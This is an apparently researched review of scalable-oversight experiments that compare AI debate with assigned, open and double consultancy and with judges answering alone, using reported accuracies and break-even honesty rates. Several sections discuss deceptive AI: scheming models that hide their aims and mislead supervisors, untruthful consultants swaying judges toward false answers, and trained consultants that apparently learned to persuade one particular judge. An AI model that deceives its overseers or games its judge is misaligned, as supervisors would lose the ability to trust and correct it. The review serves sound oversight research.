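Michael described Khan and colleagues' judge as far too exploitable for this comparison. A follow-up with a calibrated judge and trained debaters still found that debate accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. The safer conclusion from the consultancy results is that a_w falls as consultants get better at arguing. Whether overall accuracy also falls depends on how often the consultants mislead.

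### Advisers on contested claims

The COVID-19 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, shows the split most clearly because it breaks down 448 consultancies by the judge's initial belief and the side the consultant took. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge rated a claim true or false, discussed it with GPT-4o for three rounds, and then rated it again. GPT-4o could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not consult the sources themselves.

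Consultants strongly swayed judges toward both right and wrong answers. Of the judges who were wrong at the start, 74.7 percent switched to the correct answer after talking to a truthful consultant, while only 49.3 percent of those who started out right were still right after talking to an untruthful one. Overall, judges were right about 84 percent of the time with truthful consultants and 37 percent with untruthful ones. Consultancy would therefore match debate's 70.1 percent accuracy if consultants were truthful about 70 percent of the time.

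The split also helps explain why debate's lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points among sceptics. The two groups did about equally well after debate (71.1 and 69.0 percent) and with truthful consultants (86 and 82 percent). With untruthful consultants, mainstream judges were right only 29 percent of the time and sceptics 47 percent. Debate's larger lead among mainstream judges therefore came mostly from their low accuracy with untruthful consultants. The break-even rates are about 0.74 for mainstream judges and 0.63 for sceptics.

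These rates may be too high because the debate judges were a selected group who had already practiced the task. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then invited back the 51 of 68 participants who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. Both the selection and the practice could have raised debate's score, which would also raise the honesty rate consultancy needs to match it.

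The researchers repeated the comparison with two model judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and added claims about climate change that no human judged. On both topics, truthful consultants raised the models' accuracy and untruthful ones lowered it sharply, while accuracy after debate was steadier. GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while Qwen was swayed about equally by both. On the COVID-19 claims, Qwen scored 70.7 percent in debate and about 52 percent in consultancy, a 19-point drop that left it close to the score of a judge who treated truthful and untruthful consultants alike.

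The table brings the estimates together. Its last three columns come from the formula, and a negative lead means that consultancy is ahead.

| Study and judges | Accuracy with truthful consultant | Accuracy with untruthful consultant | Debate accuracy | Debate's lead at h = 0.5 | Debate's lead at h = 0.75 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 88% | 60% | 84% | 10 points | 3 points | 0.86 |
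| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | 74% | 87% | 78% | −2 points | 1 point | 0.69 (consultancy leads below) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | about 94% | about 14% | 76% | 22 points | 2 points | 0.78 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges | 84% | 37% | 70% | 9 points | −2 points | 0.70 |

In the three cases where debate led when consultants were truthful half the time, making them truthful three-quarters of the time would have removed most or all of the lead. Khan and colleagues' human judges averaged 78 percent accuracy in consultancy and 88 percent in debate. Even if those judges had been right with every truthful consultant, consultants would have had to be truthful 73 percent of the time for consultancy to match debate. If the judges were less accurate with truthful consultants, this break-even rate would be higher.

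### When judges know how often the consultant is right

These break-even rates assume that judges would treat the consultant the same way at any honesty rate. That is reasonable if nobody tells them the rate has changed. Judges who knew the consultant was right 90 percent of the time would start with odds of nine to one in the consultant's favour. They should reject the consultant's answer only if what they heard was at least nine times as likely to come from an untruthful consultant as from a truthful one. They would accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, so a_c would rise and a_w would fall.

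A judge who used this knowledge well would do at least as well as the straight line predicts, since the judge could always ignore it. The judge could also agree with the consultant every time and score h. In the 2023 study with human experts, always agreeing would beat debate's 84 percent accuracy once the consultant was truthful more than 84 percent of the time, slightly below the calculated break-even rate of 86 percent.

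Real judges may not make good use of knowing how often a consultant is right. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants mostly deferred to the model but scored 71 percent, less than the 75 percent they would have got by always following its direct answers. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but wrong in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

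Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught the model's mistakes. In 20 of them, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers first asked. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

None of these studies varied the honesty rate that judges expected while keeping the questions and the consultant the same, so they don't show how much that expectation changes judges' trust. A supervisor also rarely knows the true rate, and finding it out is much of the purpose of oversight. Blind agreement wouldn't help in training either, no matter how accurate it was on average, because the model would earn the same reward for a false answer as for a true one.

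Limiting how often a false answer is accepted can make the results depend less on the honesty rate. The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses a single model, and the person accepts its answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. This protects a_w directly, without a second expert.

The formula also assumes that the consultant's errors are unrelated to the difficulty of the question. This is true when experimenters assign the wrong answers, because they do so on easy and hard questions alike. A model that makes its own mistakes will tend to make them on harder questions, where the judge is also less likely to notice them. The values of a_w in the table may therefore be too high for a consultant that believes its wrong answer, and the true break-even rates may be higher than those listed.

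## What changes when the consultant picks the answer it argues for?

A consultant that picks its own answer is right about as often as the same model answering the question directly. Debate then has to beat a more truthful adviser, whose wrong answers are the model's own mistakes or lies rather than falsehoods an experimenter assigned at random. In March 2024, Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use this version as their baseline instead of assigned consultancy.

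### Why let an untrusted model choose?

Roger's proposal is meant for a model that may be scheming, meaning that it hides its own aims and misleads its supervisors when that serves those aims. During training, the model picks one of two answers and writes a justification. A non-expert judge then estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate is the model's reward. Over time the model learns to pick whichever answer it can make more convincing. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, even a scheming model has to argue for the truth to earn its reward. After training, users take the answer the model picks, without asking a judge.

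If the model can accurately predict how convincing its case for each answer would be, open consultancy gives the correct answer whenever the correct answer's case would be more convincing than the incorrect one's. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition just to beat a coin flip. To be right every time, it also needs a judge who can recognise how convincing a case for a correct answer ought to be.

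Assigned consultancy has an advantage only when c_c is no greater than c_i. If the two are equal, a scheming model can choose the wrong answer every time without losing anything, whereas random assignment still leaves the judge right half the time. Roger responds that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He also argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. Suppose judges are erratic, so the convincingness of each case varies widely around its average, and correct answers are only slightly more convincing on average. Let c_c be drawn from a normal distribution with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and c_i from one with mean −ε and the same σ, where ε is much smaller than σ. Debate picks the correct answer only when c_c is higher than c_i, which happens about 56 percent of the time if ε is a tenth of σ. A consultant that can't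 predict the noise does best by always choosing the side with the higher average, which is always the correct one.

This example assumes that putting the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. That leaves out rebuttal, which is most of what debate is supposed to add.

He also argues that when a question takes a long calculation, a debater with an assigned answer has little reason to work through it honestly, because half the time the result will favour the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

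Roger put a 70 percent probability on trained open consultancy beating both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. His evidence was that judges in the study by Khan and colleagues believed truthful consultants more often than untruthful ones, even though picking among drafts had narrowed the gap in win rates. Roger expected the gap to widen if measured in log odds, which he considers the natural scale for a reward. A gap can shrink in percentage points while growing in log odds. For example, if judges believe truthful consultants 90 percent of the time and untruthful ones 60 percent, the gap is 30 points and the odds differ by a factor of 6. If those rates rise to 99 and 90 percent, the gap shrinks to 9 points, but the odds differ by a factor of 11.

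### Can a judge tell without hearing the other side?

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that Roger had no grounds for assuming c_c > c_i. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one of them, as a consultancy judge does, might accept either. In a debate the judge has to choose between the two, so a more convincing case for one side makes the other less convincing. Khan concluded that the protocol affects how convincing an argument is, so Roger could not carry the same two numbers over from consultancy to debate.

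Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are working against their users. The main worry in AI control is that the model is dishonest, whereas scalable oversight is also concerned that the judge knows too little to follow the argument.

Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable models, because the interaction between arguments often matters. He held that which tasks this applied to was an empirical question, and that supervisors should be able to identify questions on which they have no useful signal. The disagreement is therefore about how often non-experts find a one-sided case for the truth more convincing than one for a falsehood. The answer could easily differ between a story with quotable evidence and a mathematical proof.

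Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, raised a different objection in the discussion of *Open consultancy*. He argued that debate training could also let the model choose its answer, since the reward for winning would teach it to pick the answer most likely to win. Open consultancy should then be compared with open debate. Michael added that he had meant assigned consultancy to measure how much information a judge gains from each protocol, which is hard to do if the judge can reach 90 percent by agreeing with the model. He had never meant it as a way to answer questions in practice. Roger accepted both points and called assigned consultancy a "debugging baseline". It can help researchers find out whether debate works as intended, but it doesn't show whether debate is the best available way to use an untrusted expert.

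### Filtering the transcripts

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate in 2024 without running new sessions. They already had two consultancies for every question, one defending each answer, with Gemini Pro 1.5, then Google's strongest model, as the consultant. For open consultancy, they looked up which answer the model gave when asked directly, with the text provided if the task had one, and kept only the consultancy that defended that answer. For open debate, they kept all the debates and labelled the debater defending the model's own answer as the protagonist.

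Open debate has practically the same accuracy as ordinary debate because the debates are the same. Researchers use the label only to separate cases where the model would have chosen correctly from cases where it would not.

The consultant chose the correct answer on 88 percent of questions in hidden-text tasks, 84 percent in text tasks where the judge saw everything, and 71 percent in a task with images. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would have had the same accuracy.

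Debate led consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was assigned an answer, but that lead disappeared or reversed when the consultant could choose. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the model's wrong choices as by its right ones. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate sided with the model somewhat less often when it was right, but rejected its answer much more often when it was wrong.

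An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose the model chooses correctly on 88 of 100 questions, and a consultancy judge accepts its choice 95 percent of the time, whether the choice is right or wrong. A debate judge accepts 80 percent of the right choices and rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices accepted (of 88) | 83.6 | 70.4 |
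| Wrong choices rejected (of 12) | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 78% |
| Wrong choices accepted (of 12) | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Consultancy has the higher average accuracy because the model chooses the right answer so often. By the formula for the honesty rate, debate would have the higher accuracy if the model were right less than about 79 percent of the time. At 71 percent, the model's accuracy on the image task, average accuracy would be 74 percent for debate and 69 percent for consultancy.

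Which measure matters depends on how the verdicts are used. Average accuracy matters to someone who only wants an answer, though following the model every time would be more accurate still. If the verdicts serve as a training reward, the judge needs to approve right answers more often than wrong ones. In the example, the judge approves a consultant's answer 95 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong, but approves a debate protagonist's answer 80 percent of the time when it is right and 40 percent when it is wrong. This is why Kenton and colleagues warned that training on a weak judge's verdicts in consultancy could amplify the model's errors, even though the same judges had the higher average accuracy.

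Debate's advantage on wrong choices was measured on fairly few questions. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions, so the model must have chosen wrongly on about 46 hidden-text questions, 102 other text questions and 37 image questions. These questions were probably also harder than average, which Kenton and colleagues give as the reason judges caught fewer wrong answers from open consultants than from assigned ones. When consultants were right, judges were about equally accurate with both kinds. The extra difficulty doesn't affect the comparison between open debate and open consultancy, because both formats split the questions using the same model's answers.

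The filtering experiment also did not test Roger's prediction, because the consultant was defending an assigned answer and had not been trained to choose the most convincing one. Roger said he was not surprised that judges failed to catch a consultant that believed something false. He thinks of open consultancy as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, so it is useful when the model knows more than its supervisors, but it can't correct the model's mistakes.

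He most wanted to see an experiment that trained a consultant to be as convincing as possible and checked whether it ended up defending answers it thought were wrong. A stricter version would add a small reward for being wrong, to test whether the pull towards honesty could overcome it.

### A mistake in the first version

Some of the open-consultancy results in the first version of the paper, published in July 2024, were wrong. Roger noticed that, on tasks where the judge saw everything, weak judges seemed to do no better with an open consultant than alone, even though they could have scored higher by trusting the consultant, a stronger model. He guessed that the judges' suspicion had cancelled out the benefit. Their suspicion was reasonable, because they weren't told that the consultant was defending its own answer.

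His comment led the researchers to check their code. They had selected transcripts using the direct answer of the judge's model instead of the consultant's. When Gemini Pro 1.0 was the judge, for example, the "open" consultant argued for whatever answer Gemini Pro 1.0 gave on its own. A judge that agreed with the consultant would therefore score the same as it did alone, even if the consultant's own direct answers were more accurate.

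The mistake could not affect sessions judged by Gemini Pro 1.5, because the judge and consultant were then the same model. These include every session of the image task, since the other judges could not process images. The changes were therefore limited to text tasks judged by the three weaker models, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0.

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose direct answer selected the transcripts | The judge's model | The consultant's model |
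| Weaker judges' accuracy in open consultancy | About the same as working alone, where they saw everything | Roughly the consultant's own accuracy |
| How often judges sided with the model's choice | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Accuracy in open debate | Unaffected | Unchanged |
| Open formats compared, weaker judges who saw everything | About level | Consultancy ahead |
| Judges reject more wrong choices in debate | Yes | Yes |

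Kenton and colleagues revised the charts on 11 July and released the second version the next day. They also added the comparison between open and assigned consultants described above. The abstract still reported that judges were less often convinced by wrong answers in debate. The later conference version keeps the corrected results.

The correction made open consultancy a much harder baseline to beat on average accuracy. It also made the weak judges look less independent, because a judge whose accuracy roughly equals the consultant's probably agrees with the consultant nearly every time.

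### People advised by a model that is usually right

Two studies from 2025 put human judges in a similar position. A fuller version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judges for the climate claims. Consultants argued for the position they preferred on these claims and were right 92.5 percent of the time. Debate still beat consultancy by 3.8 points, compared with 10.0 points on COVID-19 claims, where the consultants were right half the time.

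This result is surprising because consultancy would have led by about ten points at that honesty rate if judges had responded to consultants as they did on COVID-19. Climate judges must have responded differently, so break-even rates from one topic may not apply to another. Because the topic changed too, we can't attribute the fall from 10.0 to 3.8 points to the consultants' freedom to choose.

*Confirmation bias* looks for ways to improve on open consultancy, out of concern that people who know a model's answer, and know that it is usually right, will stop looking for reasons to doubt it. As in Kenton and colleagues' version, the model was not trained to make its answers more convincing. In the first experiment, described in the previous section, people who questioned GPT-3.5 scored slightly below the 75 percent they would have got by following its direct answers.

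Half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it as the others did. This was meant to make them consider the alternative before deferring. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies had no significant effect.

Everyone recorded a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Their initial accuracy was 55 percent, close to guessing, and they moved strongly towards the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments moved less, multiplying their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for the others.

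Reading both arguments helped most when the model was wrong, and the gain in accuracy on those questions was highly significant (p < .001). Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without, which was not a significant improvement. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a 16-point gain on those would raise the average by just 4 points. As in the 2024 experiment, a protocol can make judges more alert to errors while barely raising their average accuracy.

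People who had read the arguments still did not beat the model. Their score was not significantly below its 75 percent, while the score of people who hadn't read them was significantly lower. Readers' probabilities were also slightly worse than non-readers' by the Brier score, the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). So the arguments made people less deferential but did not make their confidence more reliable.

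In a second experiment, people read long answers written by GPT-4 and could check the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answers. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, so access to outside evidence didn't remove the tendency to agree.

These results look less hopeful than a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed that study's data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have done well by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know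 things the model does not, so it will help less as models improve.

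## Does debate beat a judge who works alone or who simply reads both sides?

Debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is right. This problem doesn't arise with direct answering, which has no consultant, or with double consultancy, in which the judge always reads a case for each answer. Debate does less well against these baselines than against assigned consultancy. With model judges, it reliably beats direct answering only when the debaters can read something the judge can't. Judges who read two separate cases have done almost as well as judges who read a debate, and in one study they did better.

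### Judges who answer alone

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues offers the broadest comparison with direct answering, covering nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. One was QuALITY, another used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third was a version of GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions, in which the debaters received an expert's explanation of the answer. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were the original GPQA, exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The ninth used college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

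Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides in three-round debates. It was also one of the four judges, and the only one that could process images. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. The table compares how judges did on the text tasks after a debate with how they did alone.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Text tasks where the judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
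| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse than alone |

On the image questions, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, because they thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters it was judging. They concluded that debate has a small advantage or none over direct answering when nothing is hidden from the judge. Even a small advantage is uncertain, because only GPT-3.5 of the four judges improved significantly, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when a study makes several such comparisons.

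Debate can beat consultancy and still leave a judge less accurate than it would be alone. When nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B were both less accurate after a debate than alone, and less accurate still after consultancy. A study that compared only debate and consultancy would not have shown that both lowered accuracy.

Judges often failed to use good arguments. The researchers read 24 debates from the visible-information tasks in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In the 12 debates about misconceptions, the most common problem, found in six, was an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

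Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly responsible, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. Training models to judge debates might help. Khan and colleagues found some support for this on QuALITY, where GPT-3.5 became a more accurate judge after training on 569 examples from human debates, labelled with the correct answers. But the story was hidden from that judge, so the result doesn't show whether training would help a judge who can read the story. In the 2024 study, asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no significant difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weak judges trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

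On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the text. So debate is a poor substitute for a text the judge could read. Oversight research mostly deals with cases where the judge can't do this, so the score with the text is more useful as an upper bound than as an alternative to debate.

### How much of the gap does debate close?

Khan and colleagues use the judge's accuracy without the story as a floor and accuracy with the story as a ceiling. They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the two that a protocol covers:

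PGR = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone).

Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48 percent alone, 75.6 percent with debate and 92.5 percent with the story. Debate recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62 percent, of the gap between judging alone and judging with the story. Consultancy, at 54 percent, recovered (54 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 13 percent. On a larger set of 400 questions, they reported that debate's performance gap recovered (PGR) was 60 percent.

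The PGR of consultancy still depends on the honesty rate. By the earlier estimate, this judge would have scored about 86 percent if consultants had been truthful in 90 percent of sessions. Consultancy would then have recovered about 85 percent of the gap, with no change in the judge or the arguments.

PGR also depends on the ceiling. Human judges in the same study scored 60 percent alone and 88 percent with debate. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the story, so they took a ceiling of 89 percent from the original QuALITY study. With that ceiling, debate recovers 28 of 29 points, or 97 percent of the gap. But Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly, so they expected the true ceiling to be higher. If it is 100 percent, debate recovers 28 of 40 points, or 70 percent.

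When the judge already sees everything, there is no hidden text to reveal, so the obvious ceiling is the debaters' accuracy when they answer on their own. The gap between that ceiling and the judge's accuracy alone is often small, which makes PGR unstable. If a judge scores 80 percent alone and the debaters score 84 percent, a gain of 2 points counts as half the gap, even though it could easily be noise. If the judge and the debaters are the same model, the gap is zero and PGR is undefined.

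### Two cases side by side

A judge who answers directly sees no arguments, so comparing debate with that baseline can't show whether the exchange between debaters matters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tests this by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy on 433 QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge.

Single consultancy is the same as assigned consultancy in earlier studies, except that the judge asks no questions. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, as before, the judge sees both cases together, and the consultants don't reply to each other.

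A judge who believes almost every consultant can still reach the right verdict if the judge's probabilities are averaged across sessions. Suppose the judge in the mining-ship example hears the consultant for the correct answer, A, and gives A a probability of 90 percent. In a separate session, the judge hears the consultant for B and gives B 70 percent, which leaves 30 percent for A. Single consultancy counts one right verdict and one wrong one. Ensembled consultancy averages the two probabilities for A to get 60 percent, so the verdict is right. The judge only has to find the truthful consultant somewhat more convincing than the untruthful one. Ensembled and double consultancy also include a case for each answer on every question, so the honesty rate no longer affects the comparison.

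The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate in two turns. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of people and GPT-4 debating in the 2023 and 2024 studies. It then debated copies of itself. Whenever it was one side's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's final confidence in that side showed which speech had worked better. The researchers then trained the model to favour the better speech, using a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred of two responses. The reward was based only on the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers. They trained a consultant the same way to win at single consultancy, and used it in all three forms of consultancy.

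The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's verdicts. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, which would have made single consultancy too easy to beat.

Judge accuracy was 4 points higher with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the consultants had no detectable effect on accuracy. The table gives average accuracy across all stages of training.

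| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% | 4 points |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% | 3 points |
| Debate | Both cases together, after each side has seen the other's opening | 77% | 2 points |

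Debate led single consultancy by 9 points and double consultancy by 2, so most of its advantage here came from giving the judge a case for each answer and letting the judge compare the two. The 9-point lead is much smaller than the 22 points that Khan and colleagues found with an untrained model judge. The studies differ in other ways, but a less credulous judge here probably explains some of the difference.

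### What is left for rebuttal?

The remaining 2 points could come from rebuttal, which double consultancy lacks, from a difference in training, or both. The debaters had trained against an opponent, while the consultants had trained alone. This could have improved the debaters' speeches even if the replies themselves were useless.

A one-turn version of the experiment supports this explanation. With only one turn each, debaters can't respond to each other, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript in debate and in double consultancy, and only the training differs. Early in training, judges were equally accurate with both. From about halfway through, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the lead over the final consultant was not significant. Judges were also equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates, so rebuttal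 may have contributed nothing to the 2-point difference.

By the end of training, debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted about 70 percent fewer, though this figure was noisy, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, it largely agreed with the trained judge about which debaters were most convincing (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about which consultants were (0.51). The consultants may have learned what persuaded one particular judge. A debater has less to gain from empty assertions if the judge can compare them with an opponent's evidence.

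An earlier report on the same project found an even smaller difference between debate and double consultancy. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024) describes one-turn debates among 16 debaters that varied in their base model, their training and the number of drafts they could choose from. Debate was significantly more accurate than ensembled consultancy, but its difference from double consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Judge accuracy also rose with the models' skill about equally in debate and in double consultancy, where the two consultants never interact. This matters because researchers often cite such a rise as evidence that debate will keep working as models improve.

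There is one hint that debate helps judges more than double consultancy does when questions are hard. In the two-turn experiment, the researchers called a question hard if the debater, before its self-play training, chose to defend the wrong answer. About a third of the questions were hard. On these, judges scored 65.7 percent with debate and 62.0 percent with double consultancy. On the easy questions, the scores were 82.5 and 82.2 percent. The researchers did not report whether the difference on hard questions was significant, and there were only about 150 such questions.

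Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one. They suggest that rebuttal may add little on QuALITY because debaters can settle a question with their opening quotes. But they found a similar result on their other tasks, including those with no text to quote.

These results don't show that rebuttal is useless in general. An 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to write an effective rebuttal, and a model judge may not recognise one, as happened with the logic puzzles. The original argument for debate assumes debaters who can find the flaw in any false claim and a judge who can check it. In these experiments, the debaters, the judge or both probably lacked these abilities.

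### The judge's own earlier answer

Another baseline is the judge's earlier answer, which Carro and colleagues recorded before each debate or consultancy in their October 2026 study. Comparing it with the final answer shows how many judges moved towards the truth and how many away from it. The researchers also balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

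People's scores rose significantly after debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), but did not change significantly after consultancy, going from 51.25 to 48.75 percent. Because the debate group started about 10 points lower, debate leads by almost 19 points if we compare the changes but by only about 9 if we compare the final scores. The percentages suggest groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a 9-point difference could easily be chance.

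The low starting point also made gains easier. If everyone in the debate group had dropped their first answer and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent without anyone learning anything. Only the 7.6 points above that are evidence that judges moved toward the truth, and chance could explain those too in a group of this size.

Two other groups in the study make the result more convincing. They also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other. Neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests, but both groups started above 50 percent, so a return to guessing can't explain their gains.

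Model judges had far more knowledge to begin with, probably because the facts were in their training data. The table shows the five commercial models when the researchers did not tell them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
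| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Three small open models became less accurate, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after both debate and consultancy, significantly after consultancy (p = 0.041), which suggests that it would have done better without either. Its final scores after the two were similar, so comparing only those scores would miss the decline.

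An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In another test, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a false belief about each topic. After debate, its overall accuracy changed only from 52.3 to 50.8 percent, but it rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with a correct belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with a false one. Reading both sides seems to have strengthened whichever belief it started with. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 percent for judges with correct beliefs and raising it from 11 to 21 percent for those with false ones. Not every model followed this pattern. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent after debate. These figures may partly reflect how models follow instructions, since the prompt told judges to answer from an assigned point of view but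 to revise it if the debate gave them good reason.

Carro and colleagues interpret their results, like those of the 2024 study, as a sign that debate may help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. The researchers call this explanation tentative. It is plausible but hard to test with these data, because they did not vary the gap in ability directly. People gained from debate, so the explanation also requires the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 to fall in the range where debate helps. It also has to account for why GPT-5.2 gained from debate when Claude Sonnet 4, which started at nearly the same accuracy, did not.

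### Experts who already disagree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to hiding the text from the judge, because a judge who lacks information is a poor stand-in for one who lacks ability. Since most of debate's successes come from hidden-text tasks, they doubt that those successes carry over to supervising AI that is more capable than the judge.

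Their own experiment therefore let weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, see the whole question. Pairs of stronger models answered multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one was right. Each model argued for the answer it had chosen, so nobody had to assign a wrong one. In debate, each model defended its answer for five turns. In double consultancy, each also wrote five turns of argument but didn't see the other's.

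They compared both with their own method, disagreement resolution. The experts try to identify the exact point on which they differ, called the crux, and either may adopt the other's answer. The discussion ends when the experts agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
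| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger expert in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Debate beat direct answering by almost 30 points, but on average it did no better than guessing between the two experts' answers. For each question, one of the experts was right, so a judge who knew only their proposed answers could have scored 50 percent by picking one at random.

Double consultancy beat the coin toss, and it was more accurate than debate in eight of the 12 combinations of test, judge and expert pair. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive methods generally outperformed double consultancy. Their results support this for disagreement resolution, which beat it in nine of the 12 combinations, but not for debate. The largest differences came on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where debate trailed double consultancy by 12 to 23 points. Five turns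 of attack and defence may have confused judges that could barely follow the subject.

This is worse for debate than the QuALITY result, where debate was slightly ahead of double consultancy. The experiments differ in whether the judge could see the source material, but also in the judges, the experts and the length of the debates. Debate training seems to have given debate its small lead on QuALITY, and Jiang and colleagues' debaters had no such training.

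Disagreement resolution has its own weakness as a form of oversight, because the judge decides very little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. The score therefore mostly reflects how often the experts settled on the truth between themselves. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If two experts agreed on a falsehood, whether by mistake or on purpose, this judge would almost certainly accept it. Debate was designed for experts who can't be trusted, so a method that relies on their good faith can't replace it, even if that method scores well.

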